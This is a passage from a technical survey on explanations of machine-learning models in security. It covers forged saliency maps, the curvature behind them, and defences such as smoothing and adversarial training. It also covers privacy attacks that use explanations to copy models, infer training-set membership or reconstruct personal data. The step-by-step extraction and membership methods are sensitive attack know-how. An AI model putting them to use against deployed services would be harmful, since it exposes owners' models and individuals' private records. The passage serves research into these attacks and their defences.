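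The last recommendation suits analysts more than designers, because an explanation method adjusted to please experts could hide faults in the detector. In a port scan, an attacker tries many ports in search of an open one. Bhusal and colleagues would trust a port-scan detector if its explanation pointed to many short connections with few successful logins. If the explanation pointed to the start time, an expert would find it incoherent, but it would show the designer a fault in the detector.

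### The same debugging with an opponent

Interest in the subject has certainly grown. Nadeem and colleagues searched Google Scholar for articles about "explainability", "learning" and "cybersecurity" and found 42 for 2015 and more than 2,600 for 2021. This count is a poor measure of research because a search engine also returns articles that mention the words only in passing. Part of the rise also reflects the spread of the word "explainability" after DARPA's programme. Drebin, for example, explained its decisions in 2014 but was not described with that term. More importantly, there is no matching count for debugging outside security, so the figures cannot show that researchers moved from that work to security.

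The review's percentages do not show this either. Nadeem and colleagues chose representative papers from each problem area, so the 58% and 22.3% partly reflect their selection, and all of the papers concern security. Their categories also make some debugging work hard to identify. Six of the papers, including LEMNA, treat the user and the designer as the same person, and 17 do not specify whom the explanations are for. The review discusses LEMNA under assistance to users, but Guo and colleagues called it a first step towards better testing and debugging of deep networks.

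How the researchers used the explanations is better evidence. The start times in CTU-13 and the time to live in Santa Barbara are the same kind of fault as the source tag on the horse pictures, and people found them in the same way, by checking whether what the model relied on made sense. Researchers even used methods from the study of attacks for debugging. The review describes how Marino and colleagues used adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to alter a model's answer, to find out why an intrusion detector had missed attacks and raised false alarms. The review describes only seven studies in which explanations help an attacker. On this evidence, security researchers adopted the original purpose of explanations and added new ones.

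Attackers change what counts as a fault in a detector, because a feature that predicts malware well is still a weak basis for detection if they can alter it. JavaScript appears in 88% of the malicious PDFs that Warnecke and colleagues examined and in about 6% of the harmless ones. Attackers use it to deliver malware, so an expert would accept it as a sound reason to flag a file, and a test on similar files would confirm its value. But an attacker may be able to avoid detection by disguising the JavaScript or doing without it, much as Lipton's borrowers could raise their credit scores by changing the features the model used.

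A designer in security therefore has to ask how easily somebody could fake each important feature, as well as whether it is a sound reason for a decision. The methods described here don't directly show either, but an expert who sees "start time" or "source port" at the top of a list can usually judge whether the feature is a sound reason. Judging how hard a feature is to fake requires knowing what attackers can change without breaking their own malware. Nadeem and colleagues knew of no way to use explanations to find tamper-resistant features, and left this as an open problem.

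## Attacks that change the explanation, from 2019

Warnecke and colleagues rated no explanation method as robust because other researchers had already changed explanations without changing the decisions. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, preprint 2017, conference publication 2019) gives the example of a doctor who trusts a changed explanation and may take a biopsy from the wrong place.

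### How the map can change when the prediction does not

A model's output and its gradient are different quantities, so one can stay still while the other moves. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \times \sin(x_2 / 0.0001)$$

For most purposes f equals x₁, because the second term never adds or subtracts more than 0.01. But the sine completes a full cycle every time x₂ changes by about 0.0006, so it is very steep. The gradient for x₁ is always 1, while the gradient for x₂ is 100 at x₂ = 0 and 0 at x₂ ≈ 0.00016. A saliency map would show x₂ as a hundred times as important as x₁ at the first point and irrelevant at the second, although the output differs by only 0.01 between them. At x₂ ≈ 0.00031 the output is back to its starting value, and the gradient for x₂ is −100.

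Averaging the gradient over a wider window removes the swing. The average slope between two points is the change in output divided by the distance, and the sine term can't change by more than 0.02. Over a window of width 1, the average gradient for x₂ is therefore at most 0.02, while the average for x₁ is still 1.

All of these gradients are correct, including the slope of 100 at x₂ = 0. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the same is true of neural networks. A saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile. Guided backpropagation had a different problem, because its maps hardly responded to the network's weights. Still, anyone who wants to know what a model relies on can learn very little from a slope that holds only over a ten-thousandth of a unit.

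### Forged heat maps

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people can hardly see. They attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation that compares the input with a reference input. One attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, and another moved the explanation map's centre of mass as far as it could. A third moved the high scores to a chosen region, for example from a truck to the cloud above it. The predicted label stayed the same in every case, and the network's confidence barely changed.

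Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack, perhaps because it averages gradients over the whole path from the baseline. In the sine example, with a baseline of 0, it would never give x₂ an attribution of more than 0.01.

Random noise also affected the maps. When the researchers randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The deliberate attacks visibly moved the maps, but the paper's appendix reports that noise left their overall shape much the same, so a person would have seen mostly the same map.

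Influence functions were fragile too. After an attack of the same size on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. In one case the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, while the training images ranked most influential changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map. They adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to make the following sum as small as possible:

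$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

Here x is the original image, x_adv is the altered image, h is the explanation, hᵗ is the map the attacker wants, g is the network's output, and γ sets how much weight the output gets. In one example, an altered picture of a dog produced the heat map of a cat. In another, the map was a line of text saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

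They attacked 100 images for each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation. Every image kept its class, the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth, and the maps closely resembled the targets. The attack also worked on three other networks. One of the researchers, Klaus-Robert Müller, had helped develop relevance propagation and the analysis of the horse pictures, so at least some of this security research came from people who had built explanation methods for debugging.

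### Curvature

Moving the input by a small step δ changes the gradient by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the input. For a linear model such as the lender's, H is zero. The gradient is (2, −3) for every applicant, so nobody can change it by altering an application. In the sine example, the second derivative reaches 0.01 / 0.0001², which is a million.

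Ghorbani and colleagues add that explanations are easier to attack when a model has more inputs. Suppose a single neuron weights d inputs equally and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√d. If an attacker changes every input by ε in whichever direction helps, the neuron's weighted sum moves by ε√d. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, and for one of 32 by 32 it is about 55. This fits their finding that smaller images were harder to attack. But it can't fully explain that finding, because in a single neuron every input's gradient grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The map can only change shape if several neurons respond differently.

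Dombrowski and colleagues explain the change of shape with geometry. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who keeps the output constant moves along this surface, and the gradient turns as the surface bends. On a circle of radius 10, a walk of 0.1 turns the perpendicular by about half a degree. On a circle of radius 0.01, a walk of 0.03 turns it almost right round. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius. A surface in many dimensions has a whole set of such numbers, called principal curvatures, and the largest one limits how far the explanation can turn:

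$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here p and p₀ are two nearby inputs with the same output, h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood, and d_g is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface. The explanation can change by at most the strongest curvature times the distance along the surface. Two images that look alike can still be far apart along a winding surface.

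The right-hand side of the bound depends on C, a constant that depends on the network's weights, and on β, which controls how sharply the activation function bends. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, has a kink at zero, where its curvature is infinite. The theorem therefore covers networks that use a smooth version called softplus, ln(1 + e^{βx})/β, which gets closer to ReLU as β increases.

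The bound can be far higher than the actual change. In the sine example, suppose x₁ falls by 0.01 while x₂ moves from 0 to 0.00016, so that the output stays constant. The path is about 0.01 long and the curvature reaches a million, so the bound on the change in the explanation is 10,000. But two arrows of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, and these two differ by about 1.4. The theorem also covers only gradients. An experiment gives better evidence that curvature causes the change. When Dombrowski and colleagues computed explanations with smaller and smaller values of β, the forged maps disappeared and the original ones came back, for all six methods.

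### What an attacker can alter, and what for

By 2024 there were enough of these attacks to need sorting. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, classified them by what the attacker can alter and what he wants to achieve. Noppel extended the scheme in his 2026 thesis, which has four points of attack:

- **The input.** The attacker may have to keep the change invisible, use the same change on every input, or stay within one small patch.
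- **The training data.** The attacker supplies poisoned examples and somebody else trains the model.
- **The model.** The attacker changes the weights or replaces the model. To pass a test before deployment, the new model must be about as accurate as the old one or make the same mistakes.
- **The whole system.** The attacker controls everything that produces the prediction and the explanation.

Researchers have studied attacks that change the input more than any other kind. Poisoning the training data seems the least promising route so far. In a master's project that Noppel describes, the researchers altered each batch of training data separately, using around 100 optimisation steps per batch. They manipulated the victim's explanations in some settings, but the attack failed if the graphics card model or the order of the batches changed.

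The attacker's aims give five types, the second of which appears only in the thesis. The examples show where each could be useful.

| Type | Prediction | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | change | ignore | ordinary evasion |
| Explanation-only | ignore | change | making a system's reasons useless |
| Prediction-preserving | keep | change | drawing a doctor to the wrong part of a scan |
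| Explanation-preserving | change | keep | evasion that leaves no trace in the heat map |
| Dual | change | change | malware that passes as harmless, with plausible reasons |

An attacker who changes the explanation may want to produce a particular heat map, or one as different as possible from the true one. His goal may also depend on the input. If he has pasted a patch onto an image, for instance, he may want to remove the patch from the heat map and leave the rest unchanged.

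### Which changes should an explanation survive?

Defining a robust explanation is harder than it sounds. Noppel and Wressnegger build their definitions from two choices. The first is which pairs of inputs the definition covers. It can cover all pairs, only those within a distance δ of each other, only those with the same predicted class, or only those that meet both conditions. The second is how similar the explanations for the two inputs must be. They may have to be identical apart from scale, differ by at most a fixed amount ε, or differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs, a condition called Lipschitz continuity.

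Some definitions imply others, so they can be ranked. If K is 5 and the guarantee covers inputs up to 0.1 apart, their explanations differ by at most 0.5, so the Lipschitz condition implies the fixed limit with ε = 0.5. The fixed limit does not imply the Lipschitz condition, because it still allows the explanation to jump by 0.5 between two almost identical inputs. In the sine example, K is a million, so the gradient is guaranteed to change by no more than 0.1 only if the input changes by no more than a ten-millionth.

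A method that returned the same map for every input would satisfy the strictest definitions of robustness but explain nothing, so a robustness score means little without a separate check of faithfulness. Noppel and Wressnegger also found that researchers had used the term "attributional robustness" for different definitions, so two methods described as having it may offer different protection.

Their most awkward finding is that the definitions of robustness conflict. Making explanations stable for inputs of the same class works against an attacker who keeps the prediction and changes the map, but not against a dual attacker, who changes the class as well. The defender could make explanations stable for all nearby inputs, but that helps an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants the map to stay the same while the class changes. If the defender instead requires the map to change noticeably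 whenever the class does, that helps a dual attacker who only wants the map to be wrong. So nobody can call an explanation method robust without naming the attacker.

### Smoothing and flatter models

The simplest defence is to smooth the explanation without changing the model. Dombrowski and colleagues make a copy of the network in which every ReLU is replaced with a softplus whose β is around 1. They compute the explanation on this copy and still take the prediction from the original network. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the input, has much the same effect. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for a one-layer network if the noise follows a particular distribution, close to a normal one. Their method needs only one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy.

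An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but this worked much less well in the experiments. The forged maps were further from their targets, and the changes to the image were as visible as before or slightly more visible.

Smoothing makes the explanation somewhat less faithful, because it describes a smoothed copy of the network rather than the network that made the decision. At an input of 0, for example, ReLU gives 0 and a softplus with β = 1 gives 0.69. Dombrowski and colleagues also observed that gradient maps with a small β look more like those of relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. This resemblance is not entirely reassuring, because guided backpropagation failed the scrambling test, so a smoothed map that passes the attack test should have to pass the scrambling test too.

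Developers can instead make the model itself flatter by adding a penalty for curvature to the loss during training. The explanation then describes the network that makes the decisions, but the penalty may change those decisions. The penalty relies on a bound like the earlier one, in which the gradients at two inputs differ by at most the size of H added up along a path between them. Computing H for a large network takes a lot of computing power, so developers approximate it, penalise only its largest eigenvalue, or penalise large weights, which also limits curvature. In the sine example, a strong enough penalty would remove the second term, and no output would change by more than 0.01. In a real network, nobody knows in advance whether removing the curved parts would change the outputs so little.

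Two other defences work on the finished explanation. One combines several explanation methods, because an attack on one usually fails on the others unless the methods are closely related or the attacker has planned for the combination. The other, tangent space projection, keeps only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary. If x₂ were the same in all real data, the projection would drop its gradient of 100. Noppel and Wressnegger report that this also works against manipulated models, because the directions come from the data, not the model.

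### Training against the attack

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Noppel extended this to explanations and tested it on small colour pictures in ten classes, with Grad-CAM heat maps as the explanations. The attacker wanted the model to predict the wrong class and produce a heat map in the shape of a square. Without a defence, the attack changed the predicted class of every test picture and produced a close enough square for 99.3% of them. Seven people had judged sample maps to decide what counted as close enough.

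The explanation-aware training repeats three steps:

1. Attack the current model, to find a small change to each training picture that alters the class, the map or both.
2. Measure how far the model's answer on the altered picture is from the right class, and how far the new map is from the map that the original model gave for the unaltered picture.
3. Adjust the model to reduce both errors.

In the simplest version the loss is

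$$CE\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, h_{\hat\theta}(x)\big)$$

where x̃ is the altered picture, y the right class, CE the usual classification loss and d the distance between two maps. The model in training is θ, the original model is θ̂, and λ sets how much the explanation counts. Earlier methods had compared the two maps only within the model being trained. Noppel points out that a model could satisfy that condition perfectly by giving the same map for everything. Tying the maps to those of the original model prevents this.

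Most forms of adversarial training kept the attack from succeeding, and they still worked when the attacker wanted a map quite different from the one used in training. But ordinary adversarial training, which takes no account of explanations, also gave strong results, and it was much faster. Noppel gives these training times, in seconds, for three common procedures:

| Procedure | Ordinary | Explanation-aware |
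|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 91 | 607 |
| TRADES | 96 | 589 |
| MART | 95 | 606 |

The explanation-aware versions take more than six times as long, so a defender should probably try ordinary adversarial training first. It may work because models with little curvature also tend to have more robust predictions, so training for one may help with the other. Both kinds of adversarial training trade some accuracy on unaltered inputs for robustness. The tests covered only one type of network, one explanation method and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

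Training a model on its explanations has a less obvious risk. It adds a term to the loss that pulls the model's maps towards a chosen target, which is also how an attacker makes a model display false reasons. Noppel and Wressnegger raise this concern about developers who train models to match maps drawn by experts, for instance to make a model rely on the animal and not the background. The model may learn to use the animal, or it may only learn to produce a map that highlights it. The same concern seems to apply to adversarial training, although its target is the original model's own map. If the original model relied on the background and the new one doesn't, the new model's map shouldn't match the old one.

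### Guarantees

These defences make an attack harder, but a few other results rule it out within limits. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and the gradient is constant inside each piece. One can estimate the largest ball around a given input that fits inside its piece, and no change within that ball can alter the gradient. For example, a single neuron that returns x − 3 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise has a gradient of 1 at an input of 5, and no change smaller than 2 can alter that gradient. A deep network has a great many pieces, so the safe distance can be very small.

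Randomised smoothing gives a weaker result that doesn't depend on the pieces. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and guarantees, with high probability, that the most important features of any input within a fixed distance will overlap with those of the original by at least a certain amount.

Both results are for gradient-based explanations, and Noppel and Wressnegger list the extension to other methods as an open problem. A guarantee at one input also does not extend to other inputs, which may be closer to a decision boundary. A more fundamental limit is that these guarantees cover only changes to the input of a given model. If someone has already manipulated the model so that its explanations are false, a guarantee only certifies that the false explanations are stable.

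### How realistic are the attackers?

Most of the attackers in these experiments have the model's weights, know which explanation method the victim uses, and can edit the input after the camera has recorded it and before the model receives it. Noppel tested what happens when the attacker lacks the victim's weights. He forged heat maps against one of three similar networks and showed the same pictures to the other two. In one setting, the Grad-CAM map's error against the forged target was 0.025 on the attacked network and 0.145 on the others, close to the 0.148 measured without any forgery. The forged explanations therefore failed on the other networks, but the backdoor trigger in the same pictures still produced the attacker's class there in at least 99.8% of cases.

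An attacker who can only send queries might first copy the model, and explanations can make copying easier. But the copy may differ from the original, so maps forged on it may not work on the original. An attacker who controls only part of the input is also at a disadvantage. When Noppel left one quarter of each picture untouched, the error of forged gradient maps was 0.199 in that quarter and at most 0.135 in the others.

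It is also unclear why anyone would carry out some of these attacks. A person who can secretly edit a medical scan can usually change the diagnosis, which does more harm than changing a heat map. Changing only the explanation makes sense if somebody would notice a wrong prediction but not a wrong reason. The explanation-preserving and dual attacks have a clearer purpose in security, where an attacker already wants to get past a detector and an analyst may be reading its explanations. However, the image experiments are weak evidence about malware. A program has to keep working after the change, and many of its features are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change them by tiny amounts. But malware does not have to look unchanged to a person, so the attacker may be able to make larger changes.

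In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment, random noise changed the explanations even without an attacker. An engineer who ranks single pixels, or other very fine features, can get different rankings because of ordinary differences between two recordings. She can check for this by adding a little noise to the input and recomputing the explanation, which is worth doing even if nobody has a reason to deceive her.

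A model's owner has the most control over its explanations, because they already have the weights, and may have something to hide from a regulator or a customer. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) is one of several works showing that an owner can make a biased model look harmless when it is examined with an explanation tool. An auditor who has to rely on the owner's explanations should therefore also examine the model's decisions, for example by comparing how it treated real applicants who differ in little except the characteristic in question.

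## Explanations that reveal the model or its data, from 2019

Even accurate explanations carry a risk. They depend on both the model and the input, so a reader can sometimes work out either one from them. In the loan example, the lender's score is 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1. An attacker who sees only scores needs three applications to find the two weights and the constant. If the lender also returns the gradient, one application is enough. The gradient, (2, −3), gives the weights. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 scores 1, and the weights contribute 6 − 6 = 0, so the constant is 1.

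Suppose he also knows that the reference applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 1, and he gets hold of the lender's letter explaining its decision to the rejected applicant. The letter lists her Shapley values, 4 for income and −3 for debt. He divides them by the weights and finds that her income is 2 above the reference and her debt is 1 above it. Her income is therefore 3 and her debt is 2, though the letter stated neither figure.

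*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen were about copying a model, nine about membership inference and four about reconstructing private data, with one study counted in two groups.

### Copying a model from its gradients

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, a preprint that became a conference paper in 2019, worked out how far the gradient trick extends to neural networks. They started with networks that have one hidden layer:

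$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\; 0)$$

Here h is the number of hidden neurons, A_i holds the weights that neuron i gives to the inputs, and w_i is that neuron's weight in the output. A neuron contributes only where A_i · x is positive, so each one has a flat boundary at which it switches on. These boundaries separate the network's flat pieces, and the gradient changes by exactly w_iA_i, or minus that, when one crosses the boundary of neuron i. The attack looks for these jumps:

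1. Draw a random line through the space of inputs.
2. Query the gradient at both ends of a stretch of the line and in the middle. Keep a half in which the gradient changes, and repeat until the stretch is tiny.
3. Subtract the gradient at one end from the gradient at the other. The difference is one neuron's weights, up to their sign.
4. Continue along the line until every neuron has turned up.
5. Query the model's output at further points and solve a set of linear equations to find the signs.

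For example, the gradient of 2 × max(x₁, 0) + 5 × max(x₂, 0) is (2, 0) where only x₁ is positive and (2, 5) where both are. The difference, (0, 5), comes from the second neuron.

Milli and colleagues proved that, for a network with h hidden neurons, this attack recovers the whole function with high probability, using a number of queries that grows as h log h regardless of the number of inputs. An attacker who sees only outputs needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as h times the number of inputs. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 78,500 weights. Each query returns 785 numbers, 784 for the gradient and one for the output, so recovering the network should take at least about 100 queries. The theorem's bound is within a logarithmic factor of that minimum. The theorem assumes that the hidden neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible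 if there are more hidden neurons than inputs.

For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 using outputs only. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the same kind of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. They helped very little when the attacker guessed the wrong design and tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

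Counting requests somewhat exaggerates the difference between gradients and outputs. A gradient for an MNIST picture has at least 784 numbers and an output has ten, so 10 gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers and 1,000 outputs contain 10,000. But a rate limit caps the number of requests and does little to restrict how much information gets out.

SmoothGrad's averaged gradients were practically as useful for copying models as the raw ones. Miura and colleagues later used gradients to copy models without sending them any real pictures. Oksuz and colleagues report that this attack produced a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a comparable attack without gradients took 20 million. A service ought to notice either number of queries.

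### Copying a model from counterfactuals

A lender is more likely to give a loan applicant a counterfactual than a gradient, which would mean little to her. For a linear model, the counterfactual can reveal just as much about the decisions. The nearest approved application to hers has an income of about 3.15 and a debt of about 1.77. The changes from her application, about +0.15 and −0.23, are in the same ratio as the weights, 2 to −3. The new point also lies on the boundary between approval and rejection. With the direction and this point, an attacker can draw the whole boundary and reproduce every decision, though not the scores. If the lender lets only income change, its answer is an income of 3.5, which gives the attacker one point on the boundary but not the direction, so the attacker needs a second point.

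Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested this attack on neural networks trained on personal records. Their attacker sends real or made-up records, receives a decision and a counterfactual for each, and trains a copy of the model on both. Each answer provides one example on each side of the decision boundary, so the training set is balanced even if the model rejects nearly everyone.

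One of the models predicted whether a person in the Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census, earned more than $50,000 a year. An attacker who had records from the same source used 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the model on 94% to 95% of test cases. An attacker who knew only how each feature was distributed on its own reached about 93%, and one who knew only the possible range of each feature reached 84% to 86%. Knowing the design of the network hardly helped, but receiving several different counterfactuals per query increased the agreement.

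Aïvodji and colleagues compare these figures with an ordinary extraction attack that used 8,059 queries and no counterfactuals and reached 81%. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of their attack. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, and the copy made without counterfactuals had an accuracy of 76.06%, which is what it would get by answering "no" for everybody. On a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers, about 78% of whom did not default, the corresponding accuracy was 77.86%. So on two of the three datasets the ordinary attack seems to have learned nothing. If that is right, the 81% is the share of people for whom the original model predicts "no", and the attacker who knew only the ranges did a few points better than a constant answer. The 93% is still a serious result, but the comparison doesn't show how well a competent attacker would do without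 counterfactuals.

Khouna and colleagues copied decision trees and random forests so that each copy gave the same answer as the original for every possible input. Their method needs a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses, and Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely offer this. Oksuz and colleagues report that Kuppa and Le-Khac copied cybersecurity models better with counterfactuals than with predictions alone.

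These attacks are hard for a model's owner to spot. Defenders usually look for suspicious patterns in a user's queries, such as many small variations on one input. Aïvodji and colleagues' attacker can avoid such patterns because none of his queries depends on an earlier answer. He could send a thousand plausible applications in one batch, or spread them over several accounts.

### Finding out who was in the training data

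Models are usually more confident about records they were trained on, and an explanation can reveal that confidence. Suppose the lender turns its score into a probability of approval, p, with the standard logistic function. The gradient is p(1 − p) × (2, −3), which is (0.5, −0.75) for an applicant with p = 0.5 and about (0.02, −0.03) for one with p = 0.99. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) measures the spread of an explanation by adding up the squared distances of its values from their mean, which gives 0.78 for the first applicant and about 0.001 for the second.

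Their attack classifies a record as training data if this spread is below a threshold. They reason that training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, so points near the boundary, where the gradient varies most, are more often records the model was not trained on. Plain gradients leaked a significant amount of information, and Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation leaked somewhat less. Because the spread is partly a proxy for the model's confidence, it should be most useful to an attacker when a service returns a label and an explanation but no confidence score.

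How much the explanations leak depends on the data. In experiments with synthetic data that had few features, the spread revealed nothing about membership, because the records were so dense that members and outsiders were equally likely to lie near the boundary. With more features, the spread was linked to membership, but with very many the link weakened as the model failed to learn. The attack worked less well on LIME and SmoothGrad than on plain gradients. Shokri and colleagues attributed this to the unnatural inputs on which these methods query the model, which can also make their explanations less faithful.

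Influence functions are a much simpler case, because their explanations consist of training records. A record in the training set was often given as an explanation of its own prediction. Shokri and colleagues therefore tried to recover the entire training set, and on data with many features they recovered nearly all of it. Random queries kept returning the same few odd records, especially mislabelled ones, so their algorithm queried regions where those records had no influence. Unusual people have more influence on a model, which puts minorities at higher risk of having their records revealed. The insurer that wanted to show drivers which past customers had influenced their premiums would have disclosed those customers' data.

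A counterfactual explanation shows an attacker how far a record is from the model's decision boundary. If training pushes the boundary away from the training records, a member of the training set should have to change more than a non-member to get a different decision. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested an attack based on this idea, and Oksuz and colleagues describe the results as uneven. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, with one counterfactual method, the attack identified 5.13% of members while misclassifying 1% of non-members as members. Guessing would have identified 1% of members at the same error rate. In several other settings, including some with the Adult dataset, the attack performed about as well as guessing.

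Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, get such a distance from LIME as well. The attacker takes LIME's linear formula, with coefficients e and a constant b, and treats the place where it equals 0.5 as the decision boundary. The distance from input x to that place is

$$d = \frac{|e \cdot x + b - 0.5|}{\|e\|}$$

When LIME explained the lender's yes-or-no decision using four equally weighted copies, its formula had coefficients of ½ and −½ and predicted ¼ for the rejected applicant. Dividing that prediction by the length of the coefficient vector, about 0.71, gives her a distance of about 0.35. For counterfactuals, the attacker measures how far the returned record is from the original.

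The attacker first needs some records whose membership he knows, perhaps from a leak or because he contributed data himself. About 30 were enough to set the threshold for LIME, and 20 to 30 each of members and non-members for counterfactuals. He also uses these records to learn whether members lie farther from the decision boundary or nearer to it, since this differed between datasets and methods. He then sends one query per person. This doesn't include the queries LIME makes to the model, because the service sends those. An earlier attack that found the boundary by trial and error needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the best attacks based on confidence.

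With LIME, the attack was right 85% of the time on a shopping dataset (Purchase-100), 71% on one of places people had visited (Location) and 64% on hospital records (Texas-100). For three ways of generating counterfactuals, the success rates were:

| Dataset | Features | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 600 | 84.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Location | 446 | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
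| Texas-100 | 6,170 | 62.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| Adult | 14 | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.2% |

The attack did no better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time, on the model trained on Adult, so that model leaked nothing. Hamdache and colleagues think this is because the model had few features and performed as well on new records as on its training data. The attack succeeded 65.5% to 84.3% of the time on photographs, with counterfactual images as explanations.

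Even an error message in place of an explanation can suggest to an attacker that a record was in the training data. On the hospital records, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 95.9% of outsiders but only 78.4% of members, because members tended to be farther from the decision boundary, where the search more often failed.

These averages don't show whether the attack can identify anyone with confidence. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people were in the hospital data. An attack that classifies 82% of members and 82% of non-members correctly would correctly name 82 people and wrongly name 1,782. Hamdache and colleagues report accuracy and AUC, while Pawelczyk and colleagues also measured how many members their attack caught at a low false-positive rate. The results do show that one failed attack isn't enough to call an explanation method private. Shokri and colleagues had found no useful signal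 in the spread of LIME's scores.

### Reconstructing a person's data

The applicant's income and debt in the example of the lender's letter are exposed whether or not she was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues describe how Luo and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on commercial tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker first sends his own records to the service and learns how the features relate to the Shapley values it returns. He then obtains another customer's report and uses that relationship to infer the customer's features from the Shapley values. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable models. Features with more influence on the model were easier to recover. This is consistent with the loan example, where a feature with a weight of 0 has a Shapley value of 0 whatever its value, so an attacker cannot infer the feature from it.

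Toma and Kikuchi showed that an attacker who has exact Shapley values for a linear regression model can reconstruct the input without error. This result is a limiting case, because commercial services usually return approximate values, and for other models the attacker has to search for an input that fits them.

Heat maps leak information in a cruder way, because they preserve the layout of the picture. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct an image from a model's prediction and a heat map, and it did better than a network given only the prediction. Duddu and Boutet correctly inferred people's race or sex more often from explanations of a model's decisions than from predictions alone. Some of the leak remained when the model had never received race or sex, because other features were correlated with them. A company that removes race from its model to avoid discrimination may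 therefore still disclose people's race through the explanations.

### How attackers get explanations, and what the explanations add

Researchers often describe these attackers as having "black-box" access, which can mean anything from a yes or no to a full gradient. Oksuz and colleagues propose sorting the attacks by how the attacker obtains the explanation:

- The service returns it in answer to his own query.
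- He computes it himself, from the service's predictions or from a copy of the model.
- Somebody else receives it and shares it, or he intercepts or steals it.
- He has inside access to the model or its training.
- The owner publishes an explanation of the whole model, such as a readable surrogate model.

Naretto and colleagues found that a published surrogate model can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does. The owner can't withdraw the surrogate once it is published.

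The review also defines a measure of what an explanation contributes to an attack:

$$\Delta_{XAI} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

M is the success of attack A, o is the model's output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries he may make. The measure is the attacker's success with the explanation minus his success without it, with everything else the same.

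Few studies compare attacks with and without explanations while holding everything else the same. Liu and colleagues reported membership attacks on photographs with an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931, far better than older methods. Much of the improvement remained when they altered patches of the picture without using any explanation. Yan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training copies of image classifiers with and without the explanations. The explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10.

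Magara and colleagues made the most careful test of this kind, examining the components of Autolycus, an attack that the three reviewers had developed. Autolycus starts from a few known records and requests an explanation of each. It changes the three features that the explanation ranks highest, one at a time, and queries the model with the changed records. It then trains a copy of the model on everything it has collected. LIME's software sorts the values of a numerical feature into bins and names the bin in its explanation, so with LIME the attack also uses the bin's edges. Suppose a record has a value of 200 and the explanation puts it between 150 and 250. Autolycus then tries 149 and 251, which reveal more about the rest of the range than the 199 and 201 it would try without the edges.

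They ran the attack on all 30 combinations of six datasets and five types of model. To test whether the ranking helped, they replaced it with a random choice of features. Compared with the random choice, the ranking changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 points with SHAP and −0.64 with LIME, neither distinguishable from zero. Bin edges did help, raising fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 on a dataset about crops.

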